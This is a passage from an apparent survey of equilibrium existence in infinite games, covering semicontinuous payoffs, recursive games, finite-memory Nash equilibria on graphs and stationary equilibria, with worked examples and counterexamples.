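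The theorem requires the set of plays leading to each outcome to belong to a class of Borel sets only slightly larger than the open and closed sets. With two players, the theorem also holds if the players are indifferent between some outcomes, but with three it does not. When players only win or lose, no player can strictly rank three outcomes, so the pattern cannot occur.

### Lower-semicontinuous payoffs

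Flesch and colleagues' 2010 theorem allows many payoff levels but restricts how payoffs can jump. Suppose the plays p₁, p₂, … agree with a play p for longer and longer. A payoff function u is lower semicontinuous if u(p) is never more than the lower limit of u(p₁), u(p₂), …, so payoffs may jump down in the limit but not up. If all payoffs are bounded and lower semicontinuous, the game has a pure subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0.

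The proof first rounds the payoffs so that they take finitely many values, which does not affect lower semicontinuity. It then removes whole plays instead of single moves. For each history h, let P₀(h) be the set of all plays that begin with h. Let i be the player who moves after h, and write ha for the history in which i then chooses action a. In each round k, the procedure calculates

dₖ₊₁(h) = maxₐ min {uᵢ(p) : p in Pₖ(ha)}.

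Player i can demand this payoff after h by choosing the action whose worst remaining play is best for player i. The new set Pₖ₊₁(h) contains the plays in the sets Pₖ(ha) that give player i at least this amount.

The demands never fall and the sets never grow. Infinitely many rounds may not be enough, in which case the procedure keeps only the plays that survived all of them and continues from there. Flesch and colleagues give an example with two actions in which this is necessary. The sets eventually stop changing, and the final sets are called P\*(h). The hardest part of the proof is showing that some play always survives.

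In the equilibrium, the players follow any play in P\* from the start of the game. If player i deviates and the game reaches a history h, the players switch to the play in P\*(h) that is worst for player i. If any player deviates from this punishment, everyone switches in the same way to punish that player.

No single deviation is profitable, because every surviving play meets the deviator's demand. The same is true of any finite number of deviations. If player i deviates infinitely often, the successive plays that the others try to follow agree with the actual play for longer and longer. None of them gives player i more than the original plan, so by lower semicontinuity, which the argument uses only here, the actual play doesn't either.

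When payoffs take finitely many values, the method also gives a folk theorem: pure subgame-perfect equilibria can produce exactly the plays from the initial position that survive elimination. Flesch and colleagues illustrate this with a stopping game in which the player who stops gets 1 and the other gets 2, while both get 0 if nobody stops. Each player can demand 1 by stopping, so the first round of elimination removes the play where nobody stops, and later rounds remove nothing more. An equilibrium can make either player stop at any of their turns. If that player refuses, the other waits for them to stop later, because this gives the waiting player 2 instead of the 1 they would get by stopping.

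Vieille and Solan's game shows why semicontinuity matters. Applied to this game, the same procedure ends after three rounds, leaving the plays in which player 1 eventually stops. These plays do not lead to an equilibrium, because player 1 can continue whenever the current play requires stopping, and the players then switch to a play in which player 1 stops later. No finite number of such deviations raises player 1's payoff above −1, but deviating forever gives player 1 a payoff of 0.

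The construction also relies on players moving one at a time. In a game with simultaneous moves, changing the punishments may require changing the players' mixed actions, and deviations from mixed actions are hard to detect. Flesch and colleagues note that a mediator like the one described earlier could solve this problem.

### Payoffs that jump up in the limit

In 2011, Roger Purves and William Sudderth proved a corresponding theorem for upper-semicontinuous payoffs, which may jump up but not down in the limit. Their methods differed from those of Flesch and colleagues. Neither theorem covers Vieille and Solan's game, because if the players stop later and later, player 1's payoff jumps up in the limit and player 2's jumps down.

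Flesch and Predtetchinski unify the two theorems in *Subgame-Perfect ε-Equilibria in Perfect Information Games with Common Preferences at the Limit* (2016). They assume that the players' preferences agree, in a certain sense, when plays approach a limit. Their equilibria are pure, and exact if the payoffs take finitely many values. Vieille and Solan's game has no pure subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for small ε, so it must violate the assumption about preferences.

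Le Roux and Pauly note that lower-semicontinuous games may have no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium if they have infinitely many players. In *Perfect information games where each player acts only once*, Cingiz, Flesch and colleagues show that the same can happen when an endless series of players each act once and want to be in the minority. However, *A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information* (2017) extends Purves and Sudderth's theorem to infinitely many players.

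### A game in which randomising fails

In 2014, Flesch and colleagues found a two-player game that has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for ε below 1/7, even if the players randomise. At each stage, the player with the move either keeps it for the next stage or passes it to the other player.

| What happens in the long run | Payoff to player 1 | Payoff to player 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Player 1 keeps the move for ever | −1 | 2 |
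| Player 2 keeps the move for ever | −2 | 1 |
| The move changes hands infinitely often | 0 | 0 |

These are the same payoffs as in the stopping game, but player 2 can no longer punish player 1 with one action. To punish player 1, player 2 has to keep the move forever, and can abandon the punishment at any stage.

Suppose the game had a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium. The earlier argument about the stopping game, with "stops" replaced by "keeps the move for ever", shows that player 2 expects at least 2 − 2ε whenever it is player 2's turn. If player 2 keeps the move for ever with probability q from then on, player 2's expected payoff is at most 2 − q, so q is at most 2ε.

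The probability q must be 0. If player 2 had a positive chance of keeping the move forever, this probability could come arbitrarily close to 1 after player 2 had kept the move for long enough, and so exceed 2ε. Player 2 therefore always gives the move back eventually. Player 1 can get 0 by passing the move every time, and so must expect at least −ε in the equilibrium. But player 2 can expect 2 − 2ε only if player 1 keeps the move forever with probability at least 1 − ε, which gives player 1 at most −1 + ε. These two bounds on player 1's payoff contradict each other if ε is below 1/7.

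The game still has a pure Nash equilibrium, as Mertens and Neyman's theorem implies. If player 1 moves first, player 1 keeps the move for ever, and player 2 threatens to keep it for ever if player 1 ever passes it. If player 2 moves first, player 2 passes the move once and then makes the same threat.

In the stopping game, payoffs are discontinuous at only one play, the one where nobody stops. In the 2014 game, they are discontinuous at every play, because all three outcomes are still possible however long the players have followed it. If there are countably many actions and bounded payoffs are discontinuous at only countably many plays, a subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium exists, though the players may have to randomise. But for every uncountable Borel set of plays, there is a two-player game whose payoffs are discontinuous only at plays in that set and which has no subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium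 for small ε.

The following table combines Le Roux and Pauly's overview with Ummels's theorem. It covers games with finitely many players, finitely many choices at each stage, bounded payoffs and no chance moves. All these games have ε-equilibria.

| Payoffs | Exact Nash equilibrium | Subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium | Exact subgame-perfect equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous | Always | Always | Always |
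| Win or lose, with Borel winning sets | Always | Always | Always |
| Upper semicontinuous | Always | Always | Not always |
| Lower semicontinuous | Not always | Always | Not always |
| Zero-sum and Borel | Not always | Always | Not always |
| Any Borel payoffs | Not always | Not always | Not always |

### Average payoffs and chance moves

The 2014 counterexample does not apply to finite turn-based games with average payoffs. If stage payoffs generated its outcomes, the players could make their averages alternate forever between values close to (−1, 2) and values close to (0, 0). Flesch and colleagues point out that no play of their game corresponds to such fluctuating averages.

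Limiting averages are in general neither upper nor lower semicontinuous, so the theorems on semicontinuous payoffs do not cover them. Existence has still been proved for some recursive games. In a recursive game, all stage payoffs are 0 until play reaches an absorbing state, where it stays forever with constant payoffs. The game is positive if no payoff in an absorbing state is negative. Flesch and colleagues proved in their other 2010 paper that every finite positive recursive turn-based game has a pure subgame-perfect ε-equilibrium for every ε > 0, even with chance moves. Without chance moves, the equilibrium can be exact.

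The proof assigns a demand d(s) to each state s, starting with 0. A plan is acceptable if it ends the game with probability 1 and, after every history, gives the player who moves at least the demand for the current state. If player i moves in state s, the new demand is

maxₐ inf Σₜ p(t | s, a) uᵢ(σₜ),

where σₜ can be any acceptable plan from state t and uᵢ(σₜ) is player i's expected payoff from it. The lower bound allows the others to punish player i, but only with plans that they would accept themselves.

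The demands never fall, and they converge because the payoffs are bounded. The players then follow an acceptable plan and switch to another one whenever somebody deviates. A player cannot benefit from keeping the game going forever, because that gives 0 and no payoff is negative. So we need only consider deviations that end the game with probability 1, and these involve only finitely many departures from the plan. With chance moves, applying the formula to the limits of the demands may not give exactly the same values back, so the theorem gives only ε-equilibria. Flesch and colleagues also mention a referee's suggestion to extend the result to all finite turn-based games in which each player's payoff is the upper limit of the stage payoffs.

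In Vieille and Solan's game, player 1 wants the game to go on forever, so the theorem fails if payoffs can be negative. But Flesch (2013) proves that subgame-perfect ε-equilibria exist with general payoffs in free transition games, where the player who moves can end the game or move it to any non-absorbing state. *Subgame perfection in recursive perfect information games* (Kuipers, Flesch and colleagues, 2020) extends this to every finite recursive turn-based game without chance moves. This theorem doesn't cover the two-state game from 1997, which includes a chance move, and neither does the theorem on positive games, because player 2 can get −1. That game still has the exact equilibrium described at the start of this section.

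### Why the original values are not enough

In 2017, János Flesch and Arkadi Predtetchinski characterised the plays that pure subgame-perfect equilibria can produce when payoffs are Borel measurable and take finitely many values. Their procedure in *A Characterization of Subgame-Perfect Equilibrium Plays in Borel Games of Perfect Information* also eliminates plays repeatedly, but it accounts for infinitely many deviations.

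Each round uses a new two-player zero-sum game to find out what player i can demand. Brice describes this game as a negotiation between a Prover and a Challenger, who represents player i. The Prover proposes a play that meets all the players' current demands, and the Challenger either accepts it or deviates at one of player i's turns. After a deviation, the Prover must propose a new play from that point. If the Challenger accepts a proposal, the Challenger receives player i's payoff from it. If the Challenger deviates infinitely often, the payoff comes from the play the two have created together. The Prover tries to minimize the Challenger's payoff.

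Brice uses these negotiations to update a list of demands, one for each state. In a large class of finite games with prefix-independent payoffs, including average payoffs, a pure subgame-perfect equilibrium can produce a play if and only if the play meets a list of demands that another update would not change. Starting with no demands, the procedure gives the following results for Vieille and Solan's game.

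| Round | Player 1's demand when player 1 moves | Player 2's demand when player 2 moves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1 | 2 |
| 3 | 0 | 2 |

The demands in round 1 are the values of the one-against-all games. Player 1 can guarantee −1 by stopping, so player 1 accepts only plays in which player 2 does not stop first. Player 2 can guarantee 1, and so rejects the play where nobody stops. In round 2, player 2 can therefore demand 2 by waiting for player 1 to stop. Player 2 is then unwilling to stop, so player 1 can demand 0 by continuing for ever. No play gives player 1 at least 0 and player 2 at least 2, so the game has no pure subgame-perfect equilibrium.

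For Nash equilibria, the demands in round 1 are enough, and we can calculate them from one player's payoffs at a time. For subgame-perfect equilibria, we also need to know which punishments the others would carry out. This depends on their own payoffs and on how the punished player could respond if they refused, so we have to calculate all the players' demands together. With average payoffs, the rounds may never end, so Brice's algorithm instead guesses a list of demands and checks whether another round would change it.

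## General transfer theorems for games on graphs, 2004 to 2018

We can build a Nash equilibrium from the solutions of the one-against-all games, whether or not the players would want to carry out their threats. Computer scientists therefore looked for one theorem that would turn any result about zero-sum games into a result about equilibria while keeping the strategies simple.

Computer scientists use games on graphs to design systems that run indefinitely, such as controllers. In the usual model, a system must meet its specification whatever its environment does. A winning strategy is then a program for the system, which a finite automaton can run if the strategy has finite memory. When different designers control different components, each component may have its own goal, and a Nash equilibrium replaces the winning strategy. Brihaye, De Pril and Schewe (2012), in *Multiplayer Cost Games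 with Simple Nash Equilibria*, argue that the strategies must be simple because real components have limited resources. Le Roux and Pauly (2016), in *Extending Finite Memory Determinacy to Multiplayer Games*, add that goals are rarely all-or-nothing. For example, we would rather a program crashed than erased the hard drive.

In most of these games, the players move a token around a finite directed graph. Each vertex belongs to one player, who chooses where the token goes next. Some graphs also have chance vertices.

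### Goals that an automaton can check

Chatterjee, Majumdar and Jurdziński proved in 2004 that finite turn-based games with chance moves have pure Nash equilibria with finite memory when every player has an ω-regular goal.

The proof converts the goals into parity goals. A parity goal assigns a whole number, called a priority, to each vertex, and the player wins if the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often is even. Suppose a player wants the token to visit both vertices s and t infinitely often. An automaton can alternate between waiting for s and waiting for t. We pair each vertex with the automaton's current mode, then give priority 0 to t when the automaton is waiting for t and priority 1 to every other pair. The player then wins exactly when priority 0 occurs infinitely often.

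Adding one such automaton for each player enlarges the graph but keeps it finite. In a zero-sum game with a parity goal, both sides have pure stationary strategies that are optimal from every vertex, even with chance moves. The 1997 construction therefore gives an equilibrium on the larger graph. On the original graph, the players have to remember the modes of the automata and who deviated first.

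### Plans that threats can support

*The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games*, by Michael Ummels and Dominik Wojtczak, identified and closed a gap in the 2004 proof. Chatterjee and colleagues had assumed that threats can turn any profile of optimal strategies into an equilibrium. The earlier game with Pass and Accept shows why this is false. Declining is optimal for player 1 from the start, but once player 2 has passed, no threat can stop player 1 from accepting.

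If goals are prefix-independent, threats can support a pure strategy profile exactly when it gives every player at least their value after every history that can occur under it. Ummels and Wojtczak call such a profile favourable and prove that every Nash equilibrium is favourable, even if the players randomise. If the goals are also ω-regular and a favourable pure profile has finite memory, adding threats gives an equilibrium with finite memory.

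An equilibrium must be favourable, because otherwise a player could gain by changing strategy. For example, if a player's value after a history of probability q is 0.5 but they win from there with probability 0.3, they could gain almost 0.2q by switching to a nearly optimal strategy at that point.

To prove that an equilibrium exists, it is now enough to find a favourable pure profile. In a finite zero-sum game with a prefix-independent goal, both sides have pure strategies that stay optimal for as long as they follow them. If every player uses such a strategy from their own one-against-all game, the profile is favourable. Every finite turn-based game with prefix-independent goals therefore has an exact pure equilibrium, even if the goals are not ω-regular. This result does not apply to the earlier coin-tossing game without an exact equilibrium, because the player's success there depends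 on a finite number of early tosses and so the goal is not prefix-independent.

### Costs that depend linearly on the past

Brihaye and colleagues apply the threat method to numerical objectives in games without chance moves. They work with costs, which players want to minimise. Let h be a history, let ρ be a play that starts where h ends, and let hρ be the complete play. A player's cost is prefix-linear if for every h there are numbers a and b, with b ≥ 0, such that

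cost(hρ) = a + b · cost(ρ) for every ρ.

The numbers may depend on the player and on h, but not on how the game continues. Since b is never negative, the past cannot reverse a player's preference between two continuations. Several common cost functions have this form.

| Cost | a | b |
|---|---|---|
| Long-run average price | 0 | 1 |
| Discounted price, after k moves | Discounted price of the first k moves | βᵏ |
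| Total price of reaching a target, before the token has reached it | Price paid so far | 1 |
| Total price of reaching a target, after the token has reached it | Price paid on the way to the target | 0 |

A game has a pure Nash equilibrium if all costs are prefix-linear and, in every one-against-all game, both sides have pure stationary strategies that are optimal from every vertex.

The proof uses the 1997 strategies, in which every player i follows fᵢ and, if player j is the first to deviate, the others switch to gⱼ. The value vᵢ(s) is now the lowest cost that player i can guarantee from vertex s. Suppose player j deviates at vertex u after history h, and let a and b be the numbers for h.

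Under the plan, the continuation from u costs player j at most vⱼ(u), because fⱼ is stationary and optimal from u. If player j deviates, the continuation costs at least vⱼ(u), because the others follow gⱼ from then on. They make no choice at u itself, since player j owns that vertex. Hence

cost of the plan ≤ a + b · vⱼ(u) ≤ cost after deviating,

and player j does not gain.

Since average prices may not converge, a player's cost is the limit superior of the averages. The punishers' strategy keeps even the limit inferior at or above the value, so the proof still works.

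### A shortest path and an average price

The players can have different kinds of costs. In an example from Brihaye and colleagues, player 1 wants to minimize the price of reaching vertex C, and player 2 wants a low average price. The token starts at A.

| From | Who chooses | To | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Player 1 | B | 1 |
| A | Player 1 | D | 2 |
| B | Player 2 | A | 1 |
| B | Player 2 | C | 1 |
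| C | Nobody | B | 3 |
| D | Nobody | B | 3 |

In player 1's game, player 2 always returns to A, so the token never reaches C. Player 1's cost is infinite whatever they do, so moving to B is optimal. In player 2's game, player 1 always moves to D. Player 2 can guarantee an average of 2 by choosing C, because the token then alternates between prices of 1 and 3.

The plan is therefore to move from A to B and then alternate between B and C. Player 1 reaches C at a cost of 2, and player 2's average cost is 2 per move. Player 2 would like to alternate between A and B, which costs only 1 per move. But if player 2 returns to A, player 1 goes through D, and the round trip costs 6 over three moves, again an average of 2.

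Action D is also optimal for player 1 in their own game. If player 1 chooses it, the resulting equilibrium gives them a total cost of 6 with no benefit to player 2. The equilibrium constructed can therefore depend on an arbitrary choice between optimal strategies.

### How much memory the players need

Each player's equilibrium strategy combines one main stationary strategy with one punishing strategy for each opponent. Brihaye and colleagues show that an automaton with at most |V| + n states can implement this strategy, where |V| is the number of vertices and n the number of players. Until somebody deviates, the automaton stores the move the plan just prescribed. The plan ends in a cycle, so this takes at most |V| + 1 states. After a deviation, the automaton stores only who deviated, which takes another n − 1 states.

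In the example, player 1 needs five states, four for the plan and one for punishing player 2. The 1997 strategies need only n + 1 states because the players observe each other's actions. Here the automaton reads only vertices, so it must store the previous move to identify who deviated. Earlier equilibrium strategies for shortest-path costs needed memory exponential in the size of the game.

As published, the theorem also allows the optimal strategies to use memory. The proof does not cover this case, because a strategy with memory that is optimal from the start may no longer be optimal after a player deviates. The wider statement is false, and a game adapted from Le Roux and Pauly gives a counterexample. Four vertices form a circle, and players 1 and 2 own them alternately. The owner of the current vertex can move the token to the next vertex or to an exit. Every move lowers both players'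 costs by 1, but their costs are infinite if the token never exits.

From their own vertices, each player can guarantee a cost of −2 by moving on once and leaving at their next turn. The opponent can prevent a lower cost by leaving immediately. These optimal strategies need only one bit of memory and the costs are prefix-linear, yet the game has no Nash equilibrium. If nobody leaves, either player would lower their cost by leaving, and if somebody leaves, that player could lower their cost by moving on and leaving later.

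According to Le Roux and Pauly, the version in De Pril's 2013 thesis has narrower conditions. It requires either prefix-linear costs and stationary optimal strategies, or prefix-independent costs and finite-memory strategies. The first case applies to shortest paths when no price is negative.

### When stationary strategies are optimal

In 2005, Hugo Gimbert and Wiesław Zielonka characterised the zero-sum games without chance moves in which stationary strategies are enough for optimal play. Each move has one of finitely many colours, which can be numbers such as payoffs. One player ranks the infinite sequences of colours, with ties allowed, and the opponent has the reverse ranking.

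For a set M of finite colour sequences, let [M] be the set of infinite sequences whose every finite beginning can be extended to a sequence in M. We write X ⊑ Y if for every sequence in X there is one in Y that is at least as good, and X ⊏ Y if some sequence in Y is better than every sequence in X. Let M* contain all finite chains of sequences from M. Both players have optimal pure stationary strategies on every finite graph if and only if the ranking and its reverse satisfy two conditions:

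- **Monotonicity:** if [xM] ⊏ [xN], then [yM] ⊑ [yN].
- **Selectivity:** [x(M ∪ N)\*K] ⊑ [xM\*] ∪ [xN\*] ∪ [xK].

These must hold for all finite sequences x and y and all sets M, N and K that a finite automaton can recognise. Monotonicity means that the past cannot reverse a player's preference between two sets of continuations. Selectivity means that a player who keeps returning to the same vertex gains nothing by mixing two kinds of loop, or by going around some loops before leaving.

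Long-run averages satisfy both conditions because the past does not affect them and mixing two loops cannot produce a higher average than the better loop alone. The goal of visiting both s and t infinitely often violates selectivity if one loop passes only through s and the other only through t. The player wins by alternating between the loops but loses by repeating only one.

Gimbert and Zielonka also showed that if the maximiser and the minimiser each have an optimal pure stationary strategy on every graph they control alone, then both have such strategies on every graph they share. It is therefore enough to check one-player games.

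### Two players with arbitrary preferences

For two players, zero-sum results lead to equilibria even without a graph or threats. Le Roux (2018), in *From winning strategy to Nash equilibrium*, considers any game in which the two players' strategies determine an outcome. Suppose that, however we divide the outcomes into wins for player 1 and wins for player 2, one player has a winning strategy. If there are finitely many outcomes and neither player's preferences contain a cycle, the game has a pure Nash equilibrium. If the winning strategies always belong to a simple class, such as finite-memory strategies, so do the equilibrium strategies.

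The proof compares the sets of outcomes that player 1 can enforce. First rank the outcomes from worst to best for player 1, breaking ties arbitrarily. To compare two sets, find the worst outcome that belongs to only one of them, and prefer the set without it. The equilibrium then comes from four steps:

1. Let M be the best set that player 1 can enforce.
2. Let m be player 2's favourite outcome in M.
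3. Let X contain all outcomes that player 1 ranks above m, together with the outcomes in M that player 1 ranks below m. Player 1 prefers X to M, since m is the worst outcome on which they differ, and so player 1 cannot enforce X.
4. Player 2 therefore has a strategy that excludes X. If player 1 enforces M and player 2 excludes X, the outcome must be m.

Player 2 cannot do better because m is their favourite outcome in M. Player 1 cannot do better because player 2 has excluded every outcome that player 1 prefers to m.

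In the game with Pass and Accept, player 1 can enforce {Stop, Decline} by declining or {Stop, Accept} by accepting. Decline is the worst outcome for player 1 on which these sets differ, so player 1 prefers {Stop, Accept}. Player 2's favourite outcome in this set is Accept, and player 2 can exclude Stop by passing. The method therefore finds the equilibrium that the 2004 argument could miss. With n outcomes, it requires determining who wins in at most n win-lose games and finding two winning strategies.

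Le Roux also proves two versions with infinitely many outcomes. One requires a fixed limit on how many times in a row a player can move to a better outcome. The other requires that each player has countably many strategies and no infinite sequence of ever better outcomes. One application is to two-player games without chance moves in which the outcome depends on the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often. If the length of the players' rankings is limited, these games have equilibria in pure stationary strategies.

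The argument does not extend directly to three players. In the following game, each player has two actions and the outcome is x, y or z.

| | Left, Near | Left, Far | Right, Near | Right, Far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | y | z | y | z |
| Bottom | z | x | y | x |

If each player only divides the outcomes into good and bad, the game has an equilibrium however they divide them. But if player 1 prefers x to y and y to z, while players 2 and 3 have the opposite preferences, the game has no equilibrium, because at least one player wants to change their action in each of the eight combinations of actions. Le Roux tried several stronger conditions for three players and found counterexamples to most of them, but left open whether some general version is true.

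### Thresholds instead of values

Le Roux and Pauly return to graphs without chance moves, where arguments based on threats work for any number of players. As in Gimbert and Zielonka's theorem, each player ranks the infinite colour sequences, with ties allowed. Such a ranking need not come from a numerical payoff. For example, a player might care first about their average payoff and use a visit to some target only to break ties. No numerical payoff can represent this ranking, because each average would need its own interval, disjoint from the others, running from the number for "target missed" to the number for "target reached". Each interval would contain a different rational number, but there are uncountably many averages and only countably many rationals.

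Without numbers, the one-against-all games have no numerical values. Le Roux and Pauly replace them with threshold games, in which player i wins if the play is strictly better for them than some fixed play ρ. All the other players try to prevent this. A future threshold game starts after a history h, and player i ranks the continuations by the complete plays that they produce. The theorems use two further conditions:

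- **Uniformly finite memory:** in each game, a single number of bits is enough for the winner of every threshold game. For future threshold games, the same number must work after every history.
- **Regular optimality:** for every finite-memory strategy, some finite automaton can read a history and decide whether the strategy is optimal from there.

Their Theorem 8 concerns all the games that can be built from a given set of colours, players and preferences. It assumes that whenever a preference belongs to the set, so does its reverse. The theorem connects the conditions as follows:

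- If all future threshold games are determined with uniformly finite memory and optimality is regular, then all players have finite-memory subgame-optimal strategies.
- If all players have such strategies and all future threshold games are determined, then every game has a Nash equilibrium with finite memory, and the future threshold games are determined with uniformly finite memory.
- If every game has a Nash equilibrium with finite memory, then all threshold games from the start are determined with uniformly finite memory.

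Several of these steps use the assumption about reverse preferences. In the last step, two players have opposite preferences, and an equilibrium between them consists of two optimal strategies. For every threshold, one of these strategies wins, so the same finite amount of memory is enough for all thresholds.

### A theorem for a single graph

A particular game may have an equilibrium even if other games with the same preferences do not. Theorem 12 of Le Roux and Pauly therefore makes assumptions about only one game:

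1. Every player's future threshold games are determined, and each side can win all those it is able to win by choosing from k fixed strategies that use T bits each.
2. For each of these strategies, an automaton with D bits can decide after which histories it is optimal.
3. The preferences satisfy the Mont condition. Take a play that eventually repeats a cycle, and suppose that inserting one detour after another before its final part makes it better every time. Then the play that takes detours for ever must be better than the original one.

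If there are n players, the game has a Nash equilibrium in which each player uses at most

n(kD + kT + log₂ k) + 1 bits.

The proof uses automata to implement the switching rule from Mertens and Neyman's argument. A player follows one of the k strategies until its automaton indicates that the strategy is no longer optimal, then switches to one that is. In the earlier argument, rounding the payoffs ensured that a player switched only finitely often. Here a player might switch forever, but the Mont condition ensures that the resulting play is still no worse than what the player could guarantee.

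This rule gives each player a subgame-optimal strategy. After a player deviates, the others use the same automata to choose a suitable punishment. The formula accounts for each player running the k strategies and their automata in parallel, remembering which strategy is in use, and using one bit to record whether anyone has deviated.

### Batteries with a limited capacity

Energy objectives show what the newer theorem adds. Suppose moves charge or drain a player's battery, which has a fixed capacity. The player cares about the lowest charge ever reached and the lowest priority that occurs infinitely often. For any given priority, a higher minimum charge is never worse.

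Brihaye and colleagues' theorem does not cover such games. A continuation that drains the battery by one unit may be harmless after one history and disastrous after another, so no fixed a and b can describe the effect of the past. The players may also need memory to win a threshold game.

However, the only facts about the past that matter are the current vertex, the current charge and the lowest charge so far. If there are |V| vertices and the charge varies over a range of E units, a finite automaton can sort the histories into at most |V|E² classes. Two histories in the same class lead to the same ranking of continuations, so optimality is regular. The Mont condition also holds, because charge and priority have only finitely many combinations, which rules out an endless series of improvements. Every such game therefore has a finite-memory Nash equilibrium.

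Le Roux and Pauly had published a simpler theorem at a conference earlier in 2016. It assumes that the preferences satisfy the Mont condition, that an automaton can sort the histories into k classes in this way, and that the future threshold games are determined with m bits. Each player then needs at most n(m + 2 log₂ k) + 1 bits. With two players, ten vertices and E = 8, this comes to about 50 bits, whereas the bound that Le Roux and Pauly derive from Theorem 12 is about 24,000. The bound is smaller because a player can run one strategy at a time and restart it when the class of the history requires a switch.

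Without a limit on the battery's capacity, optimality may not be regular. In one example, the player should take a detour exactly when the current charge equals the lowest charge so far. A finite automaton cannot check this, because the charge can rise arbitrarily far above its lowest level.

The theorems also cover a player i who uses a target to break ties between average payoffs. In the corresponding threshold games, player i needs at most one bit of memory and the opponents need none.

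### Games that separate the conditions

Le Roux and Pauly use a guessing game to show that regular optimality does not follow from the other conditions. The opponent repeats a move n times and then stops, and the player guesses whether n belongs to a set that no finite automaton can recognise, such as the square numbers. The player gets 2n, plus 1 for a correct guess. If the opponent never stops, the player's payoff is infinite.

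After any history, the player can win every winnable threshold game by guessing correctly for that n, so the future threshold games are determined with uniformly finite memory. But a subgame-optimal strategy has to guess correctly for every n, which takes unlimited memory.

If the player instead gets the extra 1 only for guessing "square" when n is a square, always guessing "square" is subgame-optimal and requires no memory. Optimality is still not regular, because guessing "not a square" is optimal exactly when n is not a square. So regular optimality is not necessary for finite-memory subgame-optimal strategies to exist, although it is sufficient.

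The game with four vertices in a circle shows that Theorem 12 needs the Mont condition. After any history, a player can win every winnable threshold game with a stationary strategy that either leaves the circle immediately, or moves on at the current vertex and leaves at the player's other vertex. Optimality is regular because the costs are prefix-linear. But each extra trip around the circle lowers the cost, while circling forever makes it infinite. The game has no equilibrium.

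The memory bound must also be uniform across thresholds. Suppose a single player earns 1 per stage by working and 0 by visiting a certain vertex. Their payoff is their long-run average if they visit infinitely often and 0 otherwise. A player who visits once after every p stages of work averages p/(p + 1). Finite memory is therefore enough to beat any threshold below 1, but the memory needed grows without limit as the threshold approaches 1. With unlimited memory, the player can visit at stages 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on and average 1. No finite-memory strategy achieves this, so the game has no finite-memory equilibrium.

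We can often solve this last problem by rounding payoffs to multiples of ε, as before, so that only finitely many thresholds matter. Le Roux and Pauly use this to show that games combining average payoffs and priorities have ε-equilibria with finite memory for any number of players.

Le Roux and Pauly left two questions open in 2016. One is whether some preference makes all threshold games from the start, but not all future threshold games, determined with uniformly finite memory. The other is what we must add to the condition on threshold games from the start to guarantee finite-memory equilibria. In 2020, Patricia Bouyer and colleagues extended Gimbert and Zielonka's criterion to zero-sum games in which the same finite memory works on every graph. This result settles neither question, because Le Roux and Pauly allow the memory to depend on the graph.

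### An outcome that both players prefer

Like the 1997 construction, these theorems may produce an equilibrium that is worse for every player than another equilibrium. In an example from Le Roux and Pauly, the token starts at vertex a, where player 1 can end the game with outcome x or move the token to b. At b, player 2 can end the game with outcome y or return the token to a. Both players would most like the game to continue forever. Between the other two outcomes, player 1 prefers x and player 2 prefers y.

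In player 1's one-against-all game, a hostile player 2 would choose y at b, so player 1 ends the game at once with x. Player 2 also plans to choose y at b, because a hostile player 1 would choose x if the token returned to a. The construction produces outcome x regardless of player 2's preferences. Continuing for ever is also an equilibrium, and it gives both players their favourite outcome.

Le Roux's method for two players also gives x if we start with the sets that player 1 can enforce. If we start with player 2's sets, it finds the better equilibrium. Player 2 cannot exclude x but can exclude y by always returning the token. Of the remaining outcomes, player 1 prefers infinite play.

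The algorithm that Chatterjee and colleagues published in 2004 has the same weakness. *The Complexity of Nash Equilibria in Stochastic Multiplayer Games* notes that it may return an equilibrium in which every player loses with probability 1, even if the game has another in which they all win with probability 1.

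## Stationary equilibria and the cost of computing an equilibrium, 2003 to 2026

Threat equilibria require players to remember at least who deviated first. Stationary strategies require no memory, but the two-state example used for the 1997 theorem has a chance move and no stationary equilibrium. Some games without chance moves also have no stationary equilibrium, and where one exists, it can be harder to find than an equilibrium with memory.

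### Games without chance moves

In some two-player games, the players move a token around a finite graph until it reaches a terminal vertex. If it never does, each player receives a fixed payoff that does not depend on which cycle the token follows. Such a game always has an equilibrium in pure stationary strategies. Gurvich and Naumova (2023), in *On Nash-Solvability of Finite Two-Person Tight Vector Game Forms*, trace this result to a 1975 theorem, a forerunner of Le Roux's method for deriving two-player equilibria from winning strategies.

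Neither the theorem nor the conclusion about stationary equilibria holds for three players. Gurvich and Oudalov (2018), in *A four-person chess-like game without Nash equilibria in pure stationary strategies*, constructed a four-player game with eight decision vertices, five terminal vertices and a single cycle. They asked whether three players would be enough. Endre Boros, Gurvich and colleagues soon found a three-player example, which has no stationary equilibrium even if the players randomise. Gurvich and Oudalov also asked whether such a game exists in which every player likes the cycle less than any terminal vertex. In their own example, two players prefer the cycle to some terminal vertices.

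Two players are enough for a counterexample if different cycles can have different average payoffs. Gurvich and Naumova describe a game in which each player owns three vertices and can move from each to any of the opponent's three. For some payoffs, this game has no pure stationary equilibrium, although every zero-sum game on the same graph has pure stationary optimal strategies. The 1975 theorem does not apply because it requires a stationary winning strategy for every division of the cycles into wins and losses. With average payoffs, such a strategy is guaranteed only when the division comes from comparing the averages with a threshold.

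### A game that requires memory

*Simple Nash Equilibria for Qualitative Multiplayer Games* (Alluwaym, Main and Schewe, 2026) gives a two-player example in which each player either wins or loses. Player 1 moves the token through a or b, player 2 then moves it through c or d, and this repeats forever. Who wins depends on which of these four vertices the token visits infinitely often.

| Vertices visited infinitely often | Who wins |
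|---|---|
| a and c, or b and d | Player 1 |
| a and d, or b and c | Player 2 |
| Three of the four | The player who uses only one vertex infinitely often |
| All four | Nobody |

Suppose both players use stationary strategies. If neither randomises, the loser can win by switching to their other vertex. If only one randomises, that player loses but could win by choosing the right vertex every time. If both randomise, both lose, and either could win by sticking to one vertex. The game therefore has no stationary equilibrium.

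One bit of memory is enough for an equilibrium. Player 1 chooses a after c and b after d, while player 2 chooses d after a and c after b. The token visits all four vertices infinitely often, so both players lose. Neither player can gain by deviating alone. If the deviating player eventually chooses the same vertex every time, the opponent's replies give a pair of vertices that wins for the opponent. If the deviating player keeps choosing both vertices, the opponent does too, and both still lose.

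### Goals for which memory is unnecessary

Alluwaym and colleagues prove that stationary subgame-perfect equilibria always exist in games without chance moves if every player has one of three kinds of goal:

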